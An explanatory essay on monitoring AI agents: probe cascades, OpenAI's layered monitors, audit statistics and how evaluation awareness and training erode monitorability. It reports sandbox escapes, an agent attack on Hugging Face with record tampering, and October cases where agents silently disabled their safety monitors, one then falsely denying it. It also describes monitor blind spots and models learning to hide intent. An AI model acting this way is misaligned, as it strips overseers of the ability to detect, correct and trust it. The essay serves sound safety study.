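Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested a two-stage monitor on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their probes detect prompts in which a user asks for help with a cyberattack. This differs from the operator's problem because the danger comes from the user, and the evidence is in the prompt before the model has done anything. People can also write as many harmful requests as they need for training, whereas the operator has only three incidents.

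The researchers note that monitoring everything with a comparably capable LLM could double the cost of running the model. A probe is much cheaper because it uses activations the model has already computed. In their tests, the best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro used as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

Their combined monitor uses two thresholds on the probe's score s:

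$$\text{verdict}=\begin{cases}\text{harmless} & s\le\tau_1\\ \text{ask the LLM} & \tau_1<s<\tau_2\\ \text{harmful} & s\ge\tau_2\end{cases}$$

When the LLM decided about 8% of cases, the combination had a lower error rate than either the probe or the LLM alone, although the error bars were wide. A cascade can outperform its LLM because the probe may be more accurate than the LLM on prompts to which the probe gives extreme scores. The researchers also report a cascade that outperformed Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. If all prompts cost the same to check, that cascade must have sent at most about 2% of them to the LLM.

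The upper threshold saves little for the operator and could cause many false alarms. If A is the share of harmless runs above τ₂ and B the share between the thresholds, the combined false positive rate is

$$F=A+B\,F_2$$

The LLM does not check the runs that make up A, so to keep F below one in a million, the operator would have to keep A below one in a million too. The first-stage probe would then need the precision that the second stage was supposed to provide. When incidents are this rare, the operator can remove the upper threshold and have the LLM check every run above τ₁.

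The researchers found that existing probe designs did poorly on long prompts. They had trained the probes on short prompts because training on long ones increased the cost more than tenfold. One reason for the poor results is that averaging over a long prompt can hide a few harmful tokens, as it does with perplexity. The probe they selected instead computes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest. This design should matter even more for agents, whose trajectories can be very long. But using the highest score also means more false alarms on longer runs, so an operator should set the threshold using harmless runs of realistic length.

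Google DeepMind used these findings when it deployed misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't fully solve jailbreaks and long conversations, and don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI uses stages to look for misbehaviour by the model itself. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), which it released on 29 October, the company describes four automated layers followed by a human response. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a news report in Spanish, they work as follows:

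1. Activation probes screen the model's internal activity, with settings that favour recall over precision.
2. An LLM reviews the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, with the same context that the agent had when it acted.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment.
4. For sensitive workloads, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

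NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that OpenAI sends two kinds of traffic straight to the reviewing LLM, without using probes first. One comes from training its most advanced models by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The other comes from internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. No incident in this traffic can be missed because a probe failed to flag it, but OpenAI pays for an LLM to review all of it.

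The third layer has two investigators. A security investigator looks for cases that may need immediate intervention, such as an agent leaving its sandbox. An alignment investigator looks for behaviour that researchers should study. Separating them makes sense because the alignment investigator can have a higher false positive rate, since a researcher can discard an uninteresting transcript the next morning, while a false security alarm may wake somebody at night.

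The reviewer and the investigator both read the agent's transcript, so a misleading transcript could fool both. Network logs are useful because they come from a separate source. For example, an agent's messages might describe a download from an internal server while the logs show a connection to the open internet. But this comparison can only help with runs that earlier layers escalate. If an agent spreads its misbehaviour across many stretches of conversation that each look harmless, the reviewer may never send the case to an investigator who could read the whole history.

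### How quickly someone can act

A monitor that runs alongside an agent has to raise the alarm before the agent does serious damage. NDTV Profit reports that the reviewer checks training runs and Codex traffic at the end of each turn, and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. Turns can be long, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. If checks were exactly 30 minutes apart and misbehaviour began at a random moment, the next check would come 15 minutes later on average.

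The highest-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, according to Diario TI. Because of false alarms, OpenAI pages people around the clock only for alerts from the training of its most advanced models. It limits pages for most other traffic to working hours and has switched them off for internal Codex use. It is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent's activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. False alarms that nobody dismissed in time would then interrupt work.

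OpenAI also applies a version of this system to some external use, specifically tool use by models above the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in its policy on dangerous capabilities. This version can pause a conversation and alert business customers, but it doesn't routinely pass cases to OpenAI's own reviewers, so every false positive may interrupt a customer.

In March 2026, OpenAI described a narrower system for monitoring its internal coding agents. According to Blockchain News, that system reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes after it ended, rated its severity and passed anomalies to safety and security teams. The October system covers far more of OpenAI's work and is meant to raise alarms while an agent is still running. It monitors all reinforcement learning runs, evaluations and tool-use environments for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship. It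 also monitors most work by somewhat less capable models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by mid-November the company was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that used tools.

The share of traffic that reaches a monitor matters as much as the monitor's recall. The March account put coverage at over 99.9%. Outside reviewers later found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring as of July. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that only about 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring. The two figures may cover different traffic. If incidents were spread evenly across traffic, a monitor with 85.5% recall would catch 80% of all incidents at 94% coverage and 64% at 75% coverage.

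### The Hugging Face incident and its replay

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its own agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an internal research model on ExploitGym, an evaluation of cybersecurity skills. The agents got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and coordinated on a message board they had improvised inside a software package store. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July and obtained credentials for its platform. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI noticed suspicious internal activity on 19 July.

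OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in those evaluations. The incident was therefore a failure of coverage, and improving the monitors' recall would not have prevented it. OpenAI's account of 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), has a section on safeguard coverage in internal evaluations.

The company later replayed the recorded behaviour with its expanded monitors switched on. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems.

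This is encouraging but weak evidence about the next incident. OpenAI ran the test itself, and nobody has published an independent check. Its staff also knew what had happened and had expanded the system in response, so the incident was closer to a training example than a test case. Even in an independent test, one success in one attempt would show with 95% confidence only that recall is above 5%. The replay also can't show how many false alarms the same settings would cause in ordinary traffic, or how quickly people would have acted. If evaluations are among the traffic for which OpenAI limits paging to working hours, an alert at six on a Friday evening could wait until Monday morning, a delay of about 63 hours and twice the margin in the replay.

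An unplanned incident in September provides better evidence about speed. During a training run, a model exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment. However, this was again a sandbox escape, the kind of incident OpenAI was best prepared for, and we can't tell from a successful alert how many other incidents raised none.

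### Auditing runs that raised no alarm

To learn what a screen misses, somebody has to look at the runs it passes as harmless. OpenAI sends the reviewing LLM a random 5% of the traffic that its probes don't flag, because it is still assessing whether they can detect unknown forms of misalignment. With an audited share a, the combined recall of the first two stages becomes

$$R=\big[R_1+a(1-R_1)\big]R_2$$

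if their errors are independent. For a probe with a recall of 95%, a 5% audit hardly matters, raising the combined recall from 85.5% to 85.7%. For a new kind of incident that the probe never flags, the audit raises it from zero to 4.5%. The main benefit is that finding one such incident can alert the operator to the whole kind.

If the probe has missed m incidents, the chance that the audit samples at least one is

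$$1-(1-a)^m$$

provided that the audit selects each of them independently. The table gives this chance for the seven undiscovered incidents in the operator's archive, assuming the screen flags none of them. It also gives the number of missed incidents needed for a 50% or 95% chance of sampling at least one.

| Share audited | Chance of sampling one of seven | Missed incidents for a 50% chance | Missed incidents for a 95% chance |
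|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.4% | 347 | 1,497 |
| 1% | 7% | 69 | 299 |
| 5% | 30% | 14 | 59 |
| 20% | 79% | 4 | 14 |

A 5% audit is therefore a good way to find a failure that has happened dozens of times, but it will probably miss one that has happened seven times. It is also expensive, because it sends the LLM more than twice as many runs as the probe in the earlier example, which flags 2% of runs.

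The required numbers can also be far too low if incidents come in batches. If 59 incidents all occur in one run and the audit selects whole runs, the chance of sampling any of them is 5%, because the audit takes all of them or none. An operator can reduce this problem by sampling separate stretches of a run, but a reviewer may then lack the context to recognise what the agent was doing.

### What an empty audit proves

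An audit that finds nothing still sets an upper limit on how common missed incidents are. If a share p of the unflagged runs are incidents, the chance of finding none in n random ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

$$p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, an operator who finds no incidents in n audited runs can be 95% confident that the incident rate is below about 3/n.

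With 2% of the operator's runs flagged, 9.8 million remain, and a 5% audit covers 490,000 of them. If the audit finds nothing, the rate of missed incidents is below about six in a million, which still allows for about 60 missed incidents among the 9.8 million runs. If the monitors have caught nine incidents, their recall could be as low as about 13%. If they missed only one incident, the operator would have to audit 95% of the unflagged runs to have a 95% chance of finding it.

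By the same rule, an operator needs three million clean audits to show that missed incidents are rarer than one in a million. At an audit rate of 5%, that requires about 60 million runs, or six months of traffic if the archive represents one month. By then the operator may have replaced the model, and audits of the old version provide little evidence about the new one. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI notes that when safeguards block an action, developers can learn less about how a model would behave without them. An operator that removes such a safeguard after a clean audit therefore can't assume that the earlier upper bound on missed incidents still holds.

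All these limits assume that the reviewer recognises an incident when it sees one. If the reviewer recognises only a share r of incidents, the limit becomes

$$p\lesssim\frac{3}{r\,n}$$

At r = 50%, the operator's limit doubles to about 12 in a million, and with a 5% audit rate there must be 119 missed incidents, rather than 59, for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At r = 0, even an audit of every run would find no incidents, so the result would be no evidence of how many were missed.

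Shared blind spots are especially harmful here because they make the probe's recall look higher than it is. Suppose there are 100 incidents and the probe flags 50. The reviewing LLM would recognise 45 of those, but only five of the 50 that the probe misses, because the rest look harmless to both. If the operator has the LLM audit everything, it will count 50 incidents, 45 of them flagged, and estimate the probe's recall at 90% when it is actually 50%. A smaller random audit would give the same estimate on average, with more random error.

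### Testing the reviewer

An operator can estimate r by adding known incidents to the audit and counting how many the reviewer recognises. Only the dangerous behaviour itself must distinguish these incidents from ordinary traffic. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. It also uses auditor agents to provoke failures, then checks whether its safeguards would detect and contain them.

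According to Diario TI, OpenAI found that monitors based on its model GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than monitors based on two related models, Terra and Luna. Part of the advantage came from a monitoring prompt that staff had optimised for Sol. OpenAI didn't publish the detection rates, so outsiders don't have a value of r to use in the formula. Such tests also show only how well monitors recognise the kinds of failure that somebody thought to include.

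An operator could instead review a random selection of audited runs much more thoroughly, with access to network logs, databases and the people affected. This would reduce the blind spots of reading transcripts alone. For example, leaked files might show up in the logs even if the transcript looked innocent. The operator could do fewer of these reviews, though, so the rule of three would give a looser limit.

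### Auditing suspicious runs more often

Nearly all the runs reviewed in a uniform audit look ordinary. The operator could audit more heavily just below the screen's threshold, where missed incidents may be more common. Suppose it audits half of the 400,000 highest-scoring unflagged runs and 3.1% of the other 9.4 million. This takes about 490,000 reviews, the same number as the uniform audit. If five of the seven missed incidents are among the higher-scoring runs, the chance of sampling at least one missed incident rises from 30% to 97%. If none are, the chance falls from 30% to 20%.

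To estimate the total number of missed incidents, the operator must correct for the unequal chances of selection:

$$\hat M=\sum_{i}\frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

The sum runs over the incidents that the audit finds, and πᵢ is the probability that the audit selected run i. An incident from the heavily audited group counts as two, and one from the rest counts as about 32. Every run must have some chance of selection, because the estimate can't account for incidents in runs the audit could never select. A single incident found among the ordinary-looking runs would raise the estimate by about 32, so the estimate would be very uncertain, but the incident would also be a strong reason to investigate.

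### Comparing monitors with other sources

Reports from users and employees offer another way to estimate what a monitor missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing what share of a second catch carries marks. If a monitor finds n₁ incidents, people report n₂, and m incidents appear on both lists, the corresponding estimate of the total is

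$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose the monitor finds 12 incidents and employees report six, four of which the monitor also found. The monitor caught two thirds of the reported incidents, so if it also caught two thirds of all incidents, there were 18. The monitor and employees together found 14, so four would remain undetected.

The March account of OpenAI's monitoring contains a result of this kind. According to Blockchain News, the monitor caught every interaction that employees had independently reported, along with others that would have gone unnoticed. Taken literally, this makes the formula's estimate of missed interactions zero. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of employee reports, which the article doesn't give. Even with 20 reports, we could be 95% confident only that the monitor's recall was above 86%.

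The estimate also assumes that the incidents employees report are no easier for the monitor to catch than the rest. But employees and the monitor are both likely to catch an agent that deletes files or argues with its user, and both may miss one that quietly copies data. The two lists will then overlap too much, so the estimated total will be too low. Records that don't depend on anybody reading the conversation, such as alerts from the servers the agent contacted, are a better second list.

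## What changes when the monitored model can respond to monitoring

A language model may behave differently because somebody is monitoring it, and its developer replaces it every few months. Both are problems for methods borrowed from hazard science, which assume that future data will come from the same source as past data, that measuring the source doesn't change it, that events are roughly independent, and that the record keeps whatever the instruments picked up. Natural hazards also break some of these assumptions. A warmer climate changes the odds of a flood, one storm raises many rivers, and an eruption can bury the station recording it. But monitoring doesn't change the hazard itself. A volcano's tremor may be faint, or distant earthquakes may drown it out, but magma rises the same way whether or not anybody has installed a seismometer.

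### A new source every few months

The forecaster for Whakaari could learn from eruptions between 2012 and 2016 and still anticipate the one in 2019 because it was the same volcano. By contrast, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and had published system cards for GPT-6.2 by the beginning of December. That interval is about half the time the operator in the earlier example needed for its clean audits.

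A new version can also make the alarm threshold unsuitable. Suppose the scores of harmless runs follow a bell curve and the operator sets the threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the average, which gives about ten false alarms in ten million runs. If a new version raises every score by one standard deviation, perhaps because it writes longer reasoning, the same threshold gives nearly 900. If it instead lowers every score by one standard deviation, false alarms almost disappear, but a recall of 90% falls to 61% (assuming that incidents' scores vary as much as those of harmless runs). The second change is more dangerous because the operator will investigate a flood of false alarms but has no obvious reason to investigate when there are almost none.

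The meaning of words in a model's reasoning can also shift during training. In March 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" appeared more often in o3's reasoning during part of its training, and referred more often to oversight outside the model's task. The researchers noticed this only after reading many transcripts. A text monitor fitted to an earlier stage of training would have had no basis for treating those words as important.

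Changing the model version does the most harm to detectors based on the model itself, including anomaly scores like those of Dubey's monitor, thresholds extrapolated from the tail, and activation probes. Checks against external evidence should last longer, because comparing an agent's claim with a tool's error message, or a transcript with network logs, works the same way for any model.

### When behaviour depends on whether the model expects a test

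Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an early study in which Apollo Research and the research programme MATS gave nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 on agents' transcripts, close to the human score of 0.996. All the models guessed "test" too often. OpenAI has since found that the ability to recognise tests grows with each generation, so an environment that seemed realistic to one model may look artificial to the next.

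This breaks the assumption that a test samples the same behaviour as deployment. Let q be the share of cases in which the model believes that somebody is testing it. Let m₁ be its rate of misbehaviour when it believes this and m₀ its rate when it doesn't. If that belief is the only difference between the two settings, then

$$\text{test rate}-\text{deployment rate}=(q_{\text{test}}-q_{\text{deploy}})(m_1-m_0)$$

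Most researchers have expected m₁ to be smaller than m₀, so that models look safer in tests than they are, and there is good evidence for this. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that a new kind of safety training reduced o3's rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information, from 13% to 0.4%. But The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed signs of test awareness from the model's reasoning, and rarer when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

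By contrast, in the finding about warnings mentioned earlier, which OpenAI reported in December 2026, the models did better in production than in comparable tests. These models had high rates of metagaming, which means reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen from outside it. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives figures from the underlying study, by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They compared six models' results on a test called "Respect warnings" with similar situations in anonymised Codex records. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

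Hsu and Arnesen found that whether a model recognised the test mattered less than what it guessed the test measured. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in material the model reads), it succeeded only 22.8% of the time. This makes sense, because the model has been trained to ignore text it takes to be planted, including a warning. The rate m₁ is then an average over different guesses, and its value changes with the details of the test. An operator can't correct for evaluation awareness by multiplying every test result by a fixed factor, because even the direction of the error may change between tests.

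The study matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and its sample was small, with six models from one company. It also did not assign the guesses at random, so an unclear warning might have caused both the wrong guess and the failure. The percentages count only awareness that the models stated. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

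Evaluation awareness mainly weakens methods that use staged cases to stand for real ones. These include forecasts of elicitation probability for agents, probes trained on incidents that auditor agents provoked, and estimates of recall from planted incidents. Simulated deployment is less exposed because it starts from real conversations, although OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in the simulated tools can still reveal the simulation to the model. Methods that score real traffic avoid this problem, but a model that behaves well only because it expects a monitor to catch it may behave badly wherever it believes, perhaps wrongly, that there is no monitor.

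Operators might search for such reasoning directly. In samples of recent traffic, OpenAI and Apollo confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of internal Codex conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT replies. Rates were much higher in the warnings study, where every situation contained a warning. At 0.01%, about 1,000 of the operator's ten million runs would include metagaming. Even if all ten incidents were among them, only 1% of these runs would be incidents. But at the earlier rate of five minutes per run, people could read all 1,000 in about 83 hours, so metagaming could be a useful reason to review a run, as long as models keep writing it down.

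### Selection for what the monitor misses

Training changes a model by making rewarded behaviour more likely and penalised behaviour less likely. If a monitor decides what to penalise, training removes the misbehaviour that the monitor catches and leaves the misbehaviour that it misses. In a simple version, the model starts with nᵢ cases of each kind of misbehaviour i, the monitor's recall for that kind is rᵢ, and each round of training removes whatever tendencies led to the cases it caught. After k rounds, the number of cases left is

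$$\sum_i n_i(1-r_i)^k$$

Suppose that 950 of 1,000 cases are obvious and the monitor catches 90% of them, while the other 50 are subtle and it catches 10% of them.

| Rounds of training | Cases of misbehaviour | Cases the monitor flags | Monitor's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 860 | 86% |
| 1 | 140 | 90 | 64% |
| 2 | 50 | 13 | 25% |
| 3 | 37 | 4.5 | 12% |

The developer sees only the third column, which falls by a factor of about 190. Actual misbehaviour falls by a factor of only 27, and nearly all of what remains is the kind that the monitor misses. The monitor has not changed, but its recall fell because the population of incidents changed, so an estimate of recall from before training no longer applies. Real training may also create new kinds of misbehaviour, or teach a model to avoid misbehaviour in general, in which case the subtle kind would decline as well.

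OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports this kind of selection. An LLM could detect models exploiting loopholes in their tasks by reading their chains of thought. Penalising the flagged reasoning did not stop most of the misbehaviour, and the models learned to hide their intent.

A monitor can influence which models are selected even if nobody connects it directly to the training algorithm. OpenAI and Apollo point out that developers turn misbehaviour caught in deployment into new evaluations, then try to improve the scores. OpenAI also tracks misalignment flags during training and uses them to decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. This is sensible, but a developer who tries twenty training recipes and keeps the one with the fewest flags will favour both recipes that produce honest models and recipes that produce models whose misbehaviour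 the monitor misses. A developer could guard against this by keeping one monitor out of all training decisions, much as a researcher holds back a test set, but that monitor stops being independent once the developer acts on its results.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has learned to act well for good reasons or has stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. In one test that gave o3 a strong incentive to falsify logs, its misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between a late stage of capabilities training and release. Its metagaming, or written reasoning about oversight, fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI and Apollo were still trying to work out which explanation applied to o3. They warn that training directly against the chain of thought, or against probes, may make models better at avoiding detection. They are therefore using what models currently write about oversight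 to validate other detection methods while people can still read it.

OpenAI's other precautions concern monitorability, which the company defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It measures monitorability during training and before deployment, and uses several layers of protection so that it doesn't depend on any single one. It has also called preserving chain-of-thought monitorability a core goal of its research.

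### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Those measurements have recently moved in the wrong direction. One of them is controllability, the share of cases in which a model can alter its own reasoning on request, for example by avoiding a certain word. OpenAI prefers low controllability because a model with little control over its reasoning can't easily disguise it. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time, and that one common type of reinforcement learning reduced controllability more than tenfold.

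Six months later, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, GPT-5.5 Thinking altered its reasoning as instructed only 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. These three figures are for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens. They can't be compared with the March figure, which is for longer reasoning, which models are less able to control. In one evaluation, telling Astra that somebody was monitoring its chain of thought was enough to make the model shorten it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

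OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from adversarial tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning within ordinary-looking text. It also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra triggered about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags.

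That last result is reassuring only if the monitor works equally well on both models. The number of flags for real misbehaviour equals the number of incidents times the monitor's recall, so if recall had halved, those flags would have halved even if the rate of misbehaviour had not changed. OpenAI's other evaluations make this less likely, but a decline in flags and a decline in monitorability should be interpreted together.

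The decline may have causes other than selection against monitors. Inc. Russia describes an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra that attributes the loss of transparency partly to greater ability and partly to the models' architecture, their training methods and efforts to save computing power. In some trials, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors. A smaller model with long reasoning can sometimes match a larger one with short reasoning and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power. Developers may therefore give up some monitorability to save money.

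Monitorability is difficult to measure because the model has to make an honest effort. According to Transformer, the system card says that if the model covertly underperformed, OpenAI "would likely be unable to catch it". The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, did not reverse the trend. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's findings that it showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and evaded chain-of-thought monitoring better in some tests.

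Selection and declining monitorability do the most damage to LLM reviewers that rely on the chain of thought. Probes remain partly useful if nobody trains the model against them. Random audits can reveal selection, but only if the auditor can catch behaviour the monitor misses.

### Copies that fail together

Two volcanoes in different countries erupt for separate reasons. Two copies of a language model have the same weights, and if both receive the same ambiguous instruction, they will often misread it in the same way. Their failures are therefore correlated. For n runs with a correlation of ρ between each pair, a common approximation to the number of independent runs that they are worth is

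$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between runs is 0.05, 1,000 runs give about as much information as 20 independent runs. When an operator tests 1,000 copies in similar circumstances and sees no incident, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the incident rate. Allowing for the correlation raises that limit to roughly 14%. Running more copies of the same test hardly helps, because the effective number of runs cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here. Testing in more varied circumstances helps because it lowers the correlation.

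Agents can also act together, so some dangers are visible only in the group. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that none of the roughly 700 agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face looked suspicious individually. This is the collective anomaly described earlier, spread over many runs. In principle, it is easy to detect by combining runs. Suppose each of 700 agents scores 0.2 standard deviations above normal, which is far too little to notice in one agent. If harmless scores are independent, the standard deviation of the 700-agent average is 0.038 times that of a single score, so the group's average is 5.3 of its own standard deviations above normal.

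But harmless agents that share a slow server or an unusual task also have correlated scores. A correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard deviation of the average to 0.107, which puts the same group only 1.9 standard deviations above normal. Shared noise caused the same problem for the GPS stations in the earthquake study. An operator should therefore compare a group of agents with other groups doing similar work, and set the alarm threshold from the variation between groups.

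The monitor may also come from the same family of models as the agent and share some of its errors. Suppose an agent misreads a safety instruction in one task in 1,000, and an unrelated monitor would misread it in one task in 100. If these errors are independent, both misread it in one task in 100,000. If the monitor is from the agent's family and shares half of the agent's misreadings, both misread it in one task in 2,000, which is 50 times as often.

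It is unclear how much real monitors share the blind spots of the models they watch, but evidence from related systems isn't encouraging. For example, the five guard models that Feng and colleagues combined made much the same mistakes. A monitor from another developer would probably share fewer errors with the agent, but it may be less capable, and it can't read the agent's activations unless the agent's developer supplies them. The operator can check for shared errors by testing candidate monitors on incidents that the first monitor missed.

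### Agents that change the record

Unlike an eruption that buries a seismometer, a model that weakens the monitoring of its work may leave no obvious gap in the data. In two cases at OpenAI in October 2026, agents doing ordinary engineering work weakened the monitoring of that work and did not report doing so.

The first is the Slack case mentioned earlier. On 3 October, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build evaluation tasks from employees' feedback on Slack, a workplace chat service, and told it not to post anything there. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), the agent first decided that this rule didn't cover automatic safety alerts. A subagent handling part of the work agreed and warned against silencing the alerts. The first agent then reversed its decision and had them suppressed. The monitor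 kept recording its findings, but nobody received them, and the agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent was copying part of another project into a user's code. Another agent had told Astra never to disable the monitor. When Astra handed the job to a subagent, it passed on a looser version of that instruction, and both Astra and the subagent took this as permission to remove the monitor. When the user asked directly whether Astra had removed it, Astra said it had not.

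TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* quotes OpenAI's two candidate explanations, "benign overpersistence" and "a propensity to evade misalignment monitoring in particular". The first is that the agents carried an instruction too far and would have treated any component that seemed to conflict with it the same way. This fits the Slack case fairly well but Astra's false answer less well, although an agent that has delegated a job might also misreport the result by mistake. Marcus Williams, an AI safety researcher at OpenAI, called the answer a lie. The company says it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation.

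Two cases are also too few to estimate how often this happens. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off. In those cases, monitoring still covered the agent but not the software it had launched. Neither of the October cases received the highest severity rating, the only one that pages OpenAI's security team immediately, and no automatic system stopped either run. An operator might reasonably rate any change to a monitor as severe, even if it has done no harm yet, because it reduces the chance of detecting later incidents.

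Both cases also show why a second copy is a weak check. In the first, the subagent noticed the problem but still carried out the order, and in the second, the subagent misread the instruction the same way its parent did.

Agents that are misbehaving may fairly often try to alter records. Arora told The Indian Express that, according to the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, roughly one in five of the agents involved had tried to tamper with records of their own activity. Tampering weakens every method that depends on transcripts. In the earlier formula for an empty audit, r is the share of incidents that the reviewer recognises, and it falls towards zero for runs whose records no longer contain the evidence. Comparing two lists of incidents also fails if both lists come from records that the agent changed.

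An operator should count a missing or interrupted monitoring record as an alarm, because monitoring may be missing precisely where something went wrong. The operator can't ignore these gaps as if they were random, the way a seismologist can usually leave out the hours when a station was offline. If ordinary faults interrupt monitoring in 0.01% of runs, this rule adds 1,000 runs to review out of ten million. An LLM could check these runs, and people could review a sample.

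Records that the agent cannot change are better still. Three US agencies published voluntary practices on 16 October that recommend routing an agent's necessary network access through a monitored gateway, as The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* reports. OpenAI already required an automated reviewer for all internal Codex use, and has now given it specific instructions to detect and block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case, a documented argument that monitoring is adequate, for every category of workload, and to automatically stop workloads that fall short.

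### Does any of this require intent?

Most of these problems can arise in a model without hidden goals, so an operator has to deal with them whether or not its model has any. Bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic without planning to, because the drug kills the ones that aren't resistant, and the table of training rounds shows the same kind of selection. A new version's scores change because its developer trained it differently, and copies fail together because they have the same weights. Evaluation awareness requires only that a model adjust its answer to what it takes the task to be, and in the study of warnings this made the models look worse.

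Where incidents occur would depend on whether the model misbehaves deliberately. Suppose a monitor has 95% recall on nine tenths of the traffic and 20% on the rest. If incidents are spread evenly across the traffic, its overall recall is 87.5%. If a model misbehaves only where it expects nobody to notice, and it is right, nearly all the incidents will fall in the last tenth, and the monitor will catch about 20% of them. There is no reason to expect accidental misreadings to concentrate there. Average recall is therefore a fair summary for accidents, but the operator should use recall on the worst-covered part of its traffic to judge how well the monitor catches deliberate evasion.

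### What volcanologists cannot do

AI operators have a large advantage over hazard scientists, who cannot return Whakaari to its state on the morning of 9 December 2019 and let it erupt again. A developer that has saved an agent's context can restart the agent from the same point hundreds of times and change one detail to see whether it matters.

OpenAI and Apollo compared two versions of a test that differ only in which scores block the model's deployment. In the first, the model learns that scoring above a certain level will block it. In the second, scoring below that level will. Over the course of training, reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly only in the first version, where the model had an incentive to do badly. This kind of comparison would be hard to make in volcanology, because it would require two volcanoes that differ in only one respect.

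The same approach could help explain the October cases. OpenAI plans to build paired evaluations, sample many continuations from the same point and probe the models' activations. One pair might consist of the original task and a copy in which a page-view counter replaces the safety monitor as the component blocking the agent. If the agent removed both equally often, overpersistence would be the better explanation. If it removed the monitor in 20% of 200 reruns and the counter in 10% of another 200, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about one time in 200. Rarer behaviour would require many more reruns, with about 4,700 of each version needed to tell 1% from 0.5% with the same confidence.

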